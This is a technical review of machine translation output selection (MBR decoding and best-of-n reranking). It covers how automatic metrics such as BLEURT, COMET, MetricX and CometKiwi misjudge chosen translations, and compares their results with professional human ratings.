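To check the conditions on the samples and pseudo-references, the researchers scored the chosen translations against real human references. With every utility, the chosen translations beat beam search on that utility's own score. For BLEURT v0.2, they also ranked all 1,000 candidates by their BLEURT score against one human translation. MBR decoding's choice had a median rank of 8, compared with 181 for the beam search output. Choosing a candidate with a second human translation as the only reference gave a median rank of 18. Using a thousand machine-made pseudo-references therefore worked better than using a single human translation, probably because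 averaging reduces the effect of any one translation's peculiarities.

These results don't show whether people like the chosen outputs, because BLEURT was used both to choose them and to score them. Selection with chrF raised the chrF score from 62.5 to 64.1, and selection with YiSi raised the YiSi score from 85.3 to 86.0, yet for English–German the raters found more errors in both cases. Such gains are predictable. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) found that, with 256 pseudo-references, each of the five utilities they tried raised its own score more than it raised any other score they measured.

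BLEURT met the condition about human preferences only in part. The translations it chose were better than beam search output, but it overestimated how good they were. BLEURT v0.2 scored them at 79.0 and the human translation at 75.6, while professional raters gave them an error score of 1.661, more than four times the human translation's 0.388.

### When selection lowered quality

MBR decoding with BLEURT v0.2 made translations worse when the generator was smaller. Freitag and colleagues repeated the English–German experiment with a generator of 93 million parameters. This time, three professional translators rated each translation from 0 (worst) to 6 (best). The method raised the average rating from 4.47 to 4.67 with the large generator. With the small one, it lowered the rating from 4.31 to 3.55, even though the BLEURT score rose slightly.

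The small generator's beam search output was nearly as good as the large one's, so its most probable translations were still decent. Its random samples were evidently much worse. MBR decoding uses those samples both as candidates and as pseudo-references, so it can select a bad translation because it resembles many other bad ones.

Selection also failed with the large generator when the researchers used a QE metric to choose from the 1,000 samples. They tried best-of-$n$ with two versions of COMET-QE.

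| Method, large generator | Average human rating, 0–6 |
|---|---|
| MBR, BLEURT v0.2 | 4.67 |
| Beam search | 4.47 |
| Best-of-$n$, COMET-QE-20 | 4.05 |
| Best-of-$n$, COMET-QE-21 | 3.44 |

Translations chosen with either version of COMET-QE scored well above beam search output on that same version. But some had crucial errors, and others had nothing to do with the source sentence. The average log-probabilities of the translations chosen with the two versions were -31.7 and -32.8, even lower than with BLEURT. Rare wording is therefore no advantage in itself, since the less probable samples chosen with COMET-QE were often bad, while BLEURT picked out good ones.

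Freitag and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding did better because, unlike best-of-$n$, it compares the samples with one another, so a translation unrelated to the source gets a low average score.

Averaging many scores can strongly protect MBR decoding from random metric errors. Suppose each metric score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. In best-of-$n$, each candidate has one score, so the luckiest of 1,000 candidates gains about 32 points from error. In MBR decoding, each candidate's score is an average over 1,000 comparisons. If their errors are independent, the error in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, and the luckiest candidate gains about 1 point.

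In practice, a metric's errors are not fully independent. If a metric scores a certain kind of translation too high whatever the reference, averaging does not remove that error, and the selected output can have the faults of that kind of translation. The comparison also helps only when enough of the samples are good, which was probably not the case with the small generator.

COMET-QE, which doesn't use reference translations, may also have been less accurate than BLEURT, whatever the selection rule. *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2021) compared metrics with professional ratings of that year's WMT systems. Metrics without references agreed less with the raters on machine translations than reference-based metrics did, and they were weak at judging single segments. The gap between 4.67 and 3.44 therefore reflects a change of metric as well as a change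 of rule.

### Changing the metric in best-of-n

In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022) kept the best-of-$n$ rule and changed the metric. They used two large generators built for WMT and two small ones trained on little more than 200,000 sentence pairs each. They took 200 candidates from every generator and chose the best either with COMET-QE alone or with a weighted mix of the generator's log-probability and four QE metrics, including COMET-QE. They set the weights on separate data so that the chosen translations scored well on COMET, a reference-based metric.

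They also ran MBR decoding with COMET on 50 candidates, and a two-stage method in which the mix shortlisted candidates for MBR. Professional translators saw the different versions of each sentence side by side and rated them from 1 (no shared meaning) to 5 (a natural translation with the same meaning). They rated 300 sentences of at most 30 words for each generator. An asterisk marks a rating significantly better than beam search's.

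| Method | German, large | Russian, large | German, small | French, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| Best-of-$n$, COMET-QE | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Best-of-$n$, weighted mix | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90* | 4.05* |
| MBR, COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79* | 4.05* |
| Weighted mix, then MBR | 4.30 | 3.72* | 3.83* | 4.09* |
| Human translation | 4.51 | 4.07 | 4.38 | 4.00 |

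Replacing COMET-QE with the mix, while keeping the same candidates and the same rule, raised the average rating by between 0.14 and 0.42 points. People rated the outputs chosen with COMET-QE alone lower than those from beam search for all four generators, though the difference was negligible for the small German one. Yet the outputs chosen with COMET-QE had higher COMET scores every time. COMET and COMET-QE are closely related, so an evaluation that used only COMET would have favoured the wrong method.

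A second group of professionals marked errors in the output of the two large generators. For Russian, they found 288 major or critical errors with beam search, 334 with best-of-$n$ using COMET-QE, and 186 with best-of-$n$ using the mix. For German, they found 139 with beam search, 204 with COMET-QE, and 109 with the mix. Switching from COMET-QE to the mix removed nearly half of these errors in both languages. The mix's improvement over beam search was statistically significant only for Russian.

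The success of the mix also shows that a method can avoid bad choices without comparing samples with one another. The mix scores each candidate separately, as COMET-QE does, but it can choose a bad translation only if several metrics overrate it or one overrates it badly. The log-probability probably also lowers the scores of the strangest candidates.

MBR decoding with COMET was significantly better than beam search for both small generators, but not for either large one. For the large German generator, the error annotators counted 161 major errors with MBR decoding and 139 with beam search.

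Selection helped these small generators most, even though it had made the output of Freitag's small generator much worse. The likely reason is that Fernandes and colleagues took the small generators' candidates from beam search, which returns only fairly probable translations. When they tried unfiltered random samples instead, most of the selection methods fell far below beam search on automatic scores. A weak generator may leave plenty of room for improvement, but selection can improve its output only if the candidates include enough decent translations.

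### Removing bad candidates from the pool

Developers can also prevent many of the bad samples. A translation model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, even absurd ones. Each absurd token is very unlikely, but together they can make up a fifth of the probability at a single step, so a long random sample will often contain one.

Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023), in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, tested epsilon sampling, which excludes tokens with a probability below 2% at each step. They drew 1,024 samples per sentence from models with 581 million parameters, ran MBR decoding with BLEURT, and had professional translators mark the errors using MQM.

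| Direction | Beam search | MBR, unfiltered samples | MBR, filtered samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 1.36 | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| English–Chinese | 4.77 | 4.12 | 3.61 |
| German–English | 1.43 | 1.40 | 1.07 |
| Chinese–English | 3.61 | 3.49 | 3.02 |

MBR decoding with BLEURT had a lower error score than beam search in all four directions, which extends the original finding to Chinese. The filtered version was significantly better than both alternatives in every direction. For German–English, nearly all the improvement came from the filter. The metric alone lowered the error score by 0.03, and filtering the samples lowered it by another 0.33.

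In one German test sentence, a security service monitored a curfew. With a looser filter, MBR decoding chose a translation in which a guard watched over "the premises". The generator had given the wrong word a probability below 2%, so the stricter filter excluded it, and MBR decoding chose a translation that correctly mentioned a curfew.

The researchers also tried a higher sampling temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely. Even with the filter in place, this raised the BLEURT score of the chosen translations in three of the four directions, but the raters found more errors in all four.

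### Is BLEURT always the better choice?

BLEURT's advantage over BLEU as a utility did not hold in every test. For the following year's contest, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022, *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*) drew 256 samples per sentence from a translation model and ran MBR decoding with three utilities. Decoding with BLEU gave the lowest (best) MQM error score for two of the three language pairs, and decoding with BLEURT gave the lowest for the third.

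| Utility | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.96 | 3.00 | 1.85 |
| COMET | 1.08 | 2.87 | 2.10 |
| BLEURT | 1.11 | 2.51 | – |

For Chinese–English, BLEURT had the lowest error score in all four kinds of text rated (news, social media, online shopping and conversation). For English–German, BLEU had the lowest error score overall, although BLEURT was better on shopping texts. Only one rater scored each German segment, so the gap of 0.15 points could be due to chance. The raters also saw no beam search output from the same model, so we can't tell from their scores how much any of the three utilities improved on beam search.

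BLEU's result is surprising because the same evaluation ranked it nineteenth of 20 metrics for agreement with human ratings. Choosing with BLEU may be a cautious strategy, because the wording that most samples share is rarely absurd if the generator is decent. Choosing with BLEURT can yield better translations that are further from the common wording, but mistakes there may be worse.

COMET did better in a smaller test. In *RMBR* (2022), three annotators ranked translations from four methods for 500 German–English sentences, and MBR decoding with COMET came first. Its candidates were the top 30 from beam search, so they included few of the strange samples that a learned metric can score wrongly.

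The human ratings all come from translation systems from 2023 or earlier, and the generators whose size Freitag's team reported had between 93 and 581 million parameters. Researchers still use the same selection methods with newer models. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) ran MBR decoding with COMET-22 and best-of-$n$ with CometKiwi-22 on language models with up to eight billion parameters, but they measured the gains with COMET-22, not human raters. They warn that gains measured with the metric that chose the output may not appear on other metrics. The older percentages are a poor guide to what readers would notice today, because a stronger generator makes fewer errors that selection could avoid, and choosing by a single metric has since failed with a stronger generator.

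## Which faults of a metric end up in the chosen outputs?

A fault in a metric affects the chosen output only if it changes which candidate ranks first, so it must raise or lower the scores of some candidates more than others. Some known faults don't do this. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024), for example, describes how COMET has partly learned to predict quality from the source text alone. This makes its scores hard to compare between sentences, but it does little harm to selection because all the candidates in a pool have the same source.

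Such a fault can be rare and still do a lot of damage, because selection returns only the top-scoring candidates. In an invented example, a generator writes 10,000 candidates, and 100 of them contain a certain error. The metric gives a very high score to 99 of the 9,900 sound candidates (1%), but it overrates candidates with the error and gives a very high score to 20 of those 100. The error then occurs in 1% of all candidates but in 20 of the 119 top-scoring ones, about 17%. An ordinary evaluation looks at typical outputs, where an error this rare hardly changes how well the metric agrees with people.

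A metric that ignores the error does less harm. Faulty candidates then get a very high score as often as sound ones, about 1% of the time, so the error is as common among the chosen outputs as in the pool. The chosen outputs can still be worse than beam search output, because random samples tend to contain more errors.

### Robustness and correlation

A metric is robust for selection if it still correctly ranks the kind of candidates that selection favours. Correlation with human ratings instead measures the metric's average agreement with raters over the outputs they scored, which are usually the finished translations of many systems.

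A metric's correlation with human ratings depends heavily on which outputs are compared. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) compared metric scores with MQM ratings of English–German translations from 2023, computing the rank correlation over all translations, among translations of the same source, and among translations of the same source that had no major errors.

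| Metric | All translations | Same source | Same source, no major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| COMET | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| GEMBA-MQM (GPT-4) | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

xCOMET-XXL, a large successor to COMET, did best over all translations, but GEMBA-MQM did best among the good ones. Part of the drop in the last column probably comes from ties, since many translations without major errors have the same human score. These figures still don't measure robustness directly, because no metric had selected the translations.

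A metric that agrees with people on average can also misjudge a few outputs very badly. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a report on translation for 1,600 languages, found that automatic metrics agreed rather well with people overall but often misjudged which words in a sentence mattered most. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), which covers the physician Galen's ancient Greek, human scores for two disastrous passages were 56.7 points below those for the rest, while COMET scores were only 4.8% lower. When a metric deducts this little for a ruined passage, a slightly higher score for wording can outweigh the deduction, unless the metric shrinks all differences equally and so leaves the ranking unchanged.

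### Length and common words

The faults of overlap metrics are fairly easy to predict from their formulas. In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich (2021) ran MBR decoding on pools of 100 samples with several versions of BLEU, chrF and METEOR. chrF has a setting for how much weight to give precision relative to recall. Precision is the share of the candidate's character sequences that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the candidate. Short candidates tend to have high precision because they contain little that could mismatch, while long ones tend to have high recall.

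The table shows the average length of the translations in tokens.

| Output | Danish–Esperanto | Azerbaijani–English | German–French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 11.91 | 15.54 | 20.19 |
| Random sample | 11.73 | 15.15 | 19.99 |
| Beam search, adjusted for length | 11.61 | 14.45 | 19.62 |
| MBR, BLEU | 11.51 | 14.41 | 19.55 |
| MBR, chrF favouring precision | 10.63 | 12.99 | 18.02 |
| MBR, chrF favouring recall | 12.50 | 15.88 | 20.89 |

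The last two rows use the same generator and the same metric with one setting changed, but the translations chosen for recall were 16% to 22% longer. Müller and Sennrich tried to remove the bias by scoring each pair of samples in both directions and combining the two scores. The chosen translations were then too short on average, at 19.40 tokens for German–French.

The chosen translations also used common words too often, though less so than beam search output did. Random samples used common and rare words about as often as the training data did, so the bias came from the overlap metrics, which score common wording higher.

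MBR decoding also removed some of the generator's own faults. Müller and Sennrich replaced some of the translations in the training data with copies of the source sentence. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, roughly half of the beam search outputs were copies, compared with fewer than 10% of the MBR outputs. A copy shares few words with real translations, so the same overlap comparison that penalised rare words also gave copies low scores.

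### Wrong numbers and names

The faults of learned metrics are harder to predict, because no formula shows what the network has learned. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) looked for these faults by reading the translations selected with each metric. They trained German–English and English–German translation models and drew 100 samples for each of about 1,000 test sentences per direction. They then ran MBR decoding on the samples with BLEU, chrF++ (a variant of chrF that also counts words) and two versions of COMET.

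In one German sentence, a musician called Green left a band in 1970, three years after its founding. MBR decoding with chrF++ chose a translation with the right year, but with COMET it chose one that gave the year as 1980. Amrhein and Sennrich found several such cases, even though most of the samples had the right numbers and names.

To measure how common the problem was, the researchers automatically extracted the numbers from the sources and translations, then checked every mismatch by hand, because a correct translation can turn "3 pm" into "15:00". Genuine errors affected 4.4% of numbers with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version. Beam search did better than any of them on the automatic count.

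The 2021 version of COMET did so badly mainly because of the pseudo-references. When Amrhein and Sennrich instead chose the sample closest to two human translations, the two versions did about equally well on numbers in translations into English, and the gap in translations from English shrank to less than three points. Both still kept fewer correct numbers than chrF++ did.

They then tested how much COMET lowers a translation's score for a wrong number. They made a single change to a human translation, either adding, deleting or replacing one digit in a number, or replacing the whole number. They made the same kinds of change to names and, for comparison, to randomly chosen nouns. They scored the original and the changed version against the same 100 samples and recorded the drop in the average score. The last column gives the results for a version of COMET that they later retrained.

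| Change | BLEU | chrF++ | COMET (2020) | COMET, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1.69 | 1.32 | 0.037 | 0.393 |
| Name | 1.70 | 2.31 | 0.068 | 0.343 |
| Other noun | 1.05 | 1.41 | 0.232 | 0.337 |

The metrics use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a column. COMET's score fell about six times as much for a changed noun as for a changed number. BLEU's score fell more for the number, and chrF++'s fell about the same for both. The comparison may slightly exaggerate COMET's fault, because a noun with a wrong letter is usually a misspelling, while a number with a wrong digit is still a normal number. But replacing a whole noun with another real noun also lowered COMET's score far more than replacing a whole number.

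Comparing machine outputs with one another only partly explains why COMET is less sensitive to changed numbers than to changed nouns. When Amrhein and Sennrich changed beam search outputs and scored them against two human translations, every kind of error lowered the COMET score more, but a changed noun still lowered it about five times as much as a changed number.

### What retraining repaired

A plausible cause was that COMET's training data contained too few examples of wrong numbers and names. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore made about 61,000 synthetic examples by inserting such errors into rated translations and subtracting a fixed penalty from each human score. They added these to the roughly 640,000 original examples and retrained the 2020 version of COMET.

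The largest of the three penalties they tried raised the average deduction for a changed number more than tenfold, making it larger than the deduction for a changed noun. But replacing a single digit still led to a smaller deduction than replacing a single letter in a noun.

The chosen translations improved less. Amrhein and Sennrich scored how well the numbers in the translations matched those in the source, from 0 to 100, counting both missing and added numbers as errors. Retraining COMET raised the score of translations chosen with it from 90.3 to 92.7 for German–English and from 89.1 to 90.2 for English–German. Translations chosen with BLEU scored 93.9 and 91.4. The retrained COMET did better than chrF++ for translation into English but not into German. The improvement was largest when about a tenth of the training data was synthetic, and adding more did not help.

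Retraining raised COMET's correlation with human ratings of whole systems by only 0.006 on average. A developer who looked only at correlation would not have noticed the fault or that retraining had partly fixed it.

Much newer metrics still have trouble with names. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to replace names in human-edited references with other names of the same type, then checked whether the score of an unchanged translation fell, as it should. When only one name was replaced, the score rose in 38% of cases for xCOMET-XXL and in 30% for MetricX-24-XXL. A metric insensitive to the name would be expected to go wrong about half the time, so these two were only weakly sensitive to it. This test doesn't measure how often selection would return a wrong name. But in MBR decoding the pseudo-references are machine outputs that may contain wrong names themselves, so the weakness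 could affect both sides of the comparison.

### Sentences that score well against any reference

Training a model to maximise a metric optimises for that metric far more strongly than selection does, and can reveal stranger faults. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models in the usual way, then continued with minimum risk training, using one metric at a time. This method repeatedly adjusts a model to make its high-scoring outputs more probable.

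Training an English–German model on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15%, but its BLEU score fell to zero and its COMET score became negative. The model had learned to ignore the source. It produced the same clumsy German text, praising a hotel's location and its helpful staff, for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and the same text with one letter capitalised for another 386. Together, these made up 36% of its output.

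BLEURT gave this text a high score whatever the reference was. On a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1, it scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." BARTScore, a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to a text, had a similar fault. A German–English model trained on it produced "Mallorca!" over and over.

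Yan and colleagues traced the hotel text to the translation training set, which contained many hotel reviews and so made such sentences easy for the model to produce. They suspect that BLEURT overrates these sentences because its own training data came partly from the same kind of corpora. Training on BLEURT ruined the models for English–German and English–Chinese, but translation into English stayed stable.

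Selection doesn't change the generator, so it can return the hotel text only if the generator writes something like it for an unrelated sentence, which an ordinary generator rarely does. The universal translations are therefore examples of text that BLEURT can overrate but that MBR decoding with BLEURT doesn't normally return. In the English–German test by Freitag and colleagues, human raters preferred the translations this method chose to those from beam search. Selection can still go wrong in a similar way, as when COMET-QE chose translations unrelated to the source.

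A metric can have serious faults even if this kind of training causes no collapse. Yan and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained models on a version of COMET, although Amrhein and Sennrich had shown that other versions were often insensitive to wrong numbers. Yan and colleagues detected collapses by looking for drops in the other metrics, and they acknowledge that this cannot reveal a fault that all the metrics share.

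### Source copies and wrong languages

Some suspected faults do not exist, at least in the expected form. A QE metric compares the candidate with the source, so one might expect a copy of the source to score very well. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, tested this on CometKiwi-XL by scoring human translations, untranslated source texts, and mixtures that began with copied source text and continued with the rest of the human translation.

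| Text scored | CometKiwi-XL score |
|---|---|
| Human translation | 0.55 |
| First 25% copied from the source | 0.46 |
| First 50% copied | 0.38 |
| First 75% copied | 0.32 |
| Source text only | 0.23 |

On average, CometKiwi-XL's score fell as more source text was left in the translation, and copying part of the source lowered the score about as much as leaving that part out. But Kocmi and colleagues also saw individual cases where a metric seemed to reward copying. *Remedy-R* (2025) reports that on a set of deliberately bad translations, COMET-22 and MetricX-24 sometimes gave high scores to copies or nonsense.

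A year later, a closely related fault affected the machine-made references that Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) describe in *In the Blind*, which were needed for WMT 2026. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents, using up to 26 combinations of model and prompt, and chose the candidate with the best average rank under MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL. A language identifier then flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were correct Indonesian that it had mistaken for Malay, which leaves about 145 genuine cases.

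Most of the documents in the wrong language were fluent translations into a related or neighbouring language with more training data. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Of 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. Fewer than 5% of all documents were in the wrong language, but the share was about 30% for these two languages.

Relying on MetricX-24 did not solve the problem, as the identifier flagged 162 of the documents it selected. Using MBR decoding with COMET to choose among the top three candidates reduced the number to 87. Some remained because several candidates in the same wrong language can raise one another's scores. Counting errors automatically did not help either, since the method whose choices had the fewest errors according to xCOMET still returned 131 flagged documents.

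A fluent Russian translation is harder for these metrics to detect than an English copy, because it expresses the whole meaning and only the language is wrong. CometKiwi's input doesn't specify the target language. Kim and colleagues found a similar weakness in metrics that do use a reference. When they replaced the reference with a translation into a third language, the MetricX-24-XXL score of an unchanged candidate worsened by only 0.78 points on average, compared with 7.11 when they replaced the reference with a neighbouring sentence in the right language. They suggest this is because these metrics are built on multilingual models, which represent similar meanings similarly whatever the language.

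Kanojia and colleagues removed every flagged document by subtracting a penalty from the score of any candidate that the identifier judged to be in the wrong language. The identifier misjudged some correct Indonesian translations, so the penalty lowered their scores too.

Human ratings then revealed another problem that the language check could not detect. The translations that the selector had kept from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within two ESA points of the strongest systems in the contest, but those it had kept from open models specialised in translation scored 14 to 17 points below those systems. The texts in the two groups were about equally difficult, judging by how well Gemini 3.1 Pro did on them, so the metrics had evidently overrated many translations by the specialised models. One possible reason is that developers tuned some of the candidate systems on the same families of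 metrics, a risk Kanojia and colleagues had warned of.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can avoid some of these faults because the prompt can state what to check. Kocmi and colleagues named the target language in the prompt to keep their LLM judges from giving high scores to fluent text in another language. *Remedy-R* trained a language model to reason about a translation before scoring it. On the set of bad translations, the model gave empty outputs scores near zero and sharply marked down copies of the source and text in the wrong language.

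LLM judges also have faults. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEMBA-MQM, running on GPT-4, often marked GPT-4's translations as error-free when human annotators had found errors in them. If the candidates come from several models, this could lead to GPT-4's translations being chosen over better ones. If all the candidates come from GPT-4, a bonus that is the same for each cannot change the ranking. But if the judge gives higher scores to a style that only some of them have, selection will favour that style too.

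### Synthetic examples and challenge sets

Metric designers try to prevent such faults by adding bad translations to the training data. For the second version of BLEURT, Freitag and colleagues describe three kinds of synthetic example: a sentence paired with itself, as a perfect match; two human translations of the same text, as a good paraphrase; and two unrelated sentences, as a complete failure. The designers added these examples because candidate pools for MBR decoding often contain very bad translations, which the ordinary training data largely lacked.

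None of the three kinds includes a translation that is good except for one wrong number. A network may learn to reject unrelated sentences and still miss small errors that change the meaning. Even when Amrhein and Sennrich retrained a metric to fix a known fault, they fixed only part of it.

Designers also use challenge sets to check a metric for particular faults. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) describes one such set, ACES, in which each example has a source, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one, with a label for the type of error. The metric passes if it scores the good translation higher.

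In 2021 the WMT organisers tested COMET by comparing correct human translations with versions in which they had swapped the numbers, and COMET usually scored the correct ones higher. This test is easier than choosing from a pool, because any deduction for the wrong number, however small, was enough to pass. In a pool, the candidate with the wrong number may also have better wording, so the deduction has to outweigh that advantage. Amrhein and Sennrich found that replacing one human translation with another changed the COMET score by an average of 0.111, up or down. Changing a number lowered it by only 0.037, a third as much, so an ordinary difference in wording could easily decide the choice.

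A challenge set also covers only the errors that its designers thought of. The test of source copying was careful and gave a clear result, but it included no examples of fluent Russian in place of Kazakh. Reading the outputs that a metric selects can reveal faults that nobody has listed, which is how Amrhein and Sennrich first noticed the wrong numbers. They also saw translations with reversed meanings and nonsensical German compound words, but did not measure how common these were.

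## Does choosing by a single metric still help when the generator is already strong?

In the most direct human evaluation, choosing by a single metric did not improve on a strong generator's ordinary output overall, and it made the output clearly worse for some languages. Choosing by the combined rankings of several metrics did help.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, translated with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model from 2023. They put five example translations in the prompt and drew 128 samples per sentence with epsilon sampling, which excludes very unlikely tokens. They chose among the samples with 17 metrics, using MBR decoding for the reference-based metrics and best-of-$n$ for the QE metrics. The baseline was the same model's greedy output.

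Gemini was a much stronger translator than the generators in the earlier experiments. In 2022, using BLEURT as the utility improved on beam search output that had five times the error score of a human translation. Gemini's greedy output had a lower error score than the human reference for five of the six language pairs that people rated, although poor references may partly explain this.

### Each metric scored its own choices highest

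Kovacs and colleagues scored all the chosen outputs with 14 of the metrics, using human references for the metrics that needed them. The table shows some of the results, averaged over 14 language pairs. Higher scores are better except for MetricX, which predicts an MQM error score from 0 to 25.

| Chosen with | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-23-XXL | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
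| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.656 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.899 | 84.4 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 49.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi-23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 76.7 | 51.7 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 |
| BLEURT | 1.35 | 83.8 | 78.6 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 53.2 |
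| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 58.6 |

For every reference-based metric, the outputs selected with that metric scored best on it, though chrF tied with its close variant chrF++. This is inevitable for a QE metric but not for MBR decoding, which selects outputs using pseudo-references, while the final scores use a human reference.

Outputs chosen with one metric also scored well on related metrics. Choosing with MetricX-QE lowered the MetricX error score more than choosing with any metric outside the MetricX family did. Outputs chosen with CometKiwi-23-XXL got the second-highest XCOMET-XXL score, and both metrics belong to the COMET family. Scores on overlap metrics were lower, however. Choosing with MetricX cut the MetricX error score by nearly 60%, but chrF fell from 57.2 to 50.3.

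Kovacs and colleagues call this pattern metric bias, in which selection raises scores on the chosen metric and related metrics by more than quality improves. The bias also matters in contests, and Koehn, Lakougna and colleagues (2025) warned that their preliminary automatic ranking of that year's WMT systems might favour those that used QE reranking or MBR decoding.

### What the raters found

The scores alone can't show how much of the improvement was real, since a fall in chrF may only mean that the wording is less common. Kovacs and colleagues therefore had people use MQM to rate translations of 400 source segments for each of six language pairs. The English–German and Chinese–English texts came from WMT, and the raters saw them in context. The texts for the other four pairs came from FLORES-200, a multilingual test set, and the raters saw each segment alone.

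The table gives average error scores, so lower is better. An asterisk marks a significant difference from greedy decoding. All pairs are translations from English, except Chinese–English.

| Output | German | Chinese–English | Swahili | Hausa | Hindi | Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 2.22 | 2.56 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 1.74 |
| MetricX | 2.38 | 3.15* | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
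| MetricX-QE | 2.32 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 2.60* |
| XCOMET-XXL | 2.74 | 3.04* | – | – | – | – |
| CometKiwi-23-XXL | 2.96* | 2.98 | – | – | – | – |
| COMET-22 | 2.07 | 2.65 | – | – | – | – |
| AfriCOMET | – | – | 0.97 | 1.17 | – | – |
| AfriCOMET-QE | – | – | 1.44* | 1.29 | – | – |
| IndicCOMET | – | – | – | – | 0.93 | 2.29* |
| Human reference | 2.52 | 2.42 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.50* | 1.94 |

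AfriCOMET and IndicCOMET are versions of COMET for African and Indian languages. They did no better than the general metrics.

In 18 of the table's 24 comparisons between a single metric and greedy decoding, the metric's choices had more errors. The difference was significant in six of these, and the metric's choices were never significantly better. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant difference among 24, in either direction. Across all six pairs, greedy decoding had an error score of 1.52, MetricX 1.59 and MetricX-QE 1.77. Only MetricX-QE differed significantly from greedy decoding.

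MetricX estimated a large improvement for the outputs chosen with it, giving them an error score 0.92 points lower than greedy output, while the raters' score was 0.07 points higher. The two figures are on the same scale but cover different sets of languages, so the comparison is rough.

Only one rater judged each segment, but that rater judged every version of it, so a rater's strictness or leniency affected all the methods equally. A single rater's mistakes still add noise, but random noise would tend to hide real differences rather than produce six significant ones in the same direction.

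### The seller who was out of stock

Kovacs and colleagues give an example of how choosing by a metric can lead to a fluent mistranslation. In a Chinese text, the writer phones a seller to ask whether an order has shipped. The seller replies that it hasn't and can only go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding, whether with MetricX or XCOMET-XXL, chose a translation in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet".

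The table shows four of the outputs. The metrics that need a reference used a human one here.

| Chosen with | Reason for the delay | Rater's error score | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-23-XXL | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | "not yet" | 1 | 0.659 | 0.999 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| MetricX, XCOMET-XXL | not in stock | 11 | 0.259 | 1.000 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| MetricX-QE | not shipped yet | 0 | 0.438 | 0.997 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
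| CometKiwi-23-XXL | not ready yet | 0 | 0.264 | 0.998 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

The rater gave the out-of-stock translation 10 points for accuracy errors, in the claim about stock and the words "this afternoon", and one point for fluency. MetricX still gave it the best score of the four. XCOMET-XXL gave all four almost the maximum score, so a difference of a thousandth put the worst one first. This risk is greater with a strong generator, because most of its candidates score near the top of the scale.

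CometKiwi-23-XXL and COMET-22 both scored the mistranslation below the greedy output. But COMET-22 may not have detected the error, since it gave the same score, 0.68, to a translation in which the rater found no errors.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is that MetricX never sees the source. It compares each candidate only with the pseudo-references, so a mistake that many of them share can look correct. Suppose that a share $q$ of the pseudo-references contain a certain mistake, and that the metric deducts $d$ points whenever a candidate and a pseudo-reference disagree about that fact. A correct candidate then loses $qd$ points on average and a mistaken one loses $(1-q)d$. The mistaken candidate's disadvantage is the difference:

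$$(1-q)d-qd=(1-2q)d$$

If 10% of the pseudo-references contain a mistake, the metric still applies 80% of the intended deduction to an output that makes it. If 40% contain it, the metric applies only 20% of the deduction, which slightly smoother wording can outweigh. If more than half contain it, the mistake raises the output's score.

Shared mistakes in the pseudo-references may not explain the error in the seller example, because nobody has reported how many of the 128 samples described the item as out of stock. They can't be the only cause, since MetricX also scored the mistranslation above the greedy output when it used a human reference.

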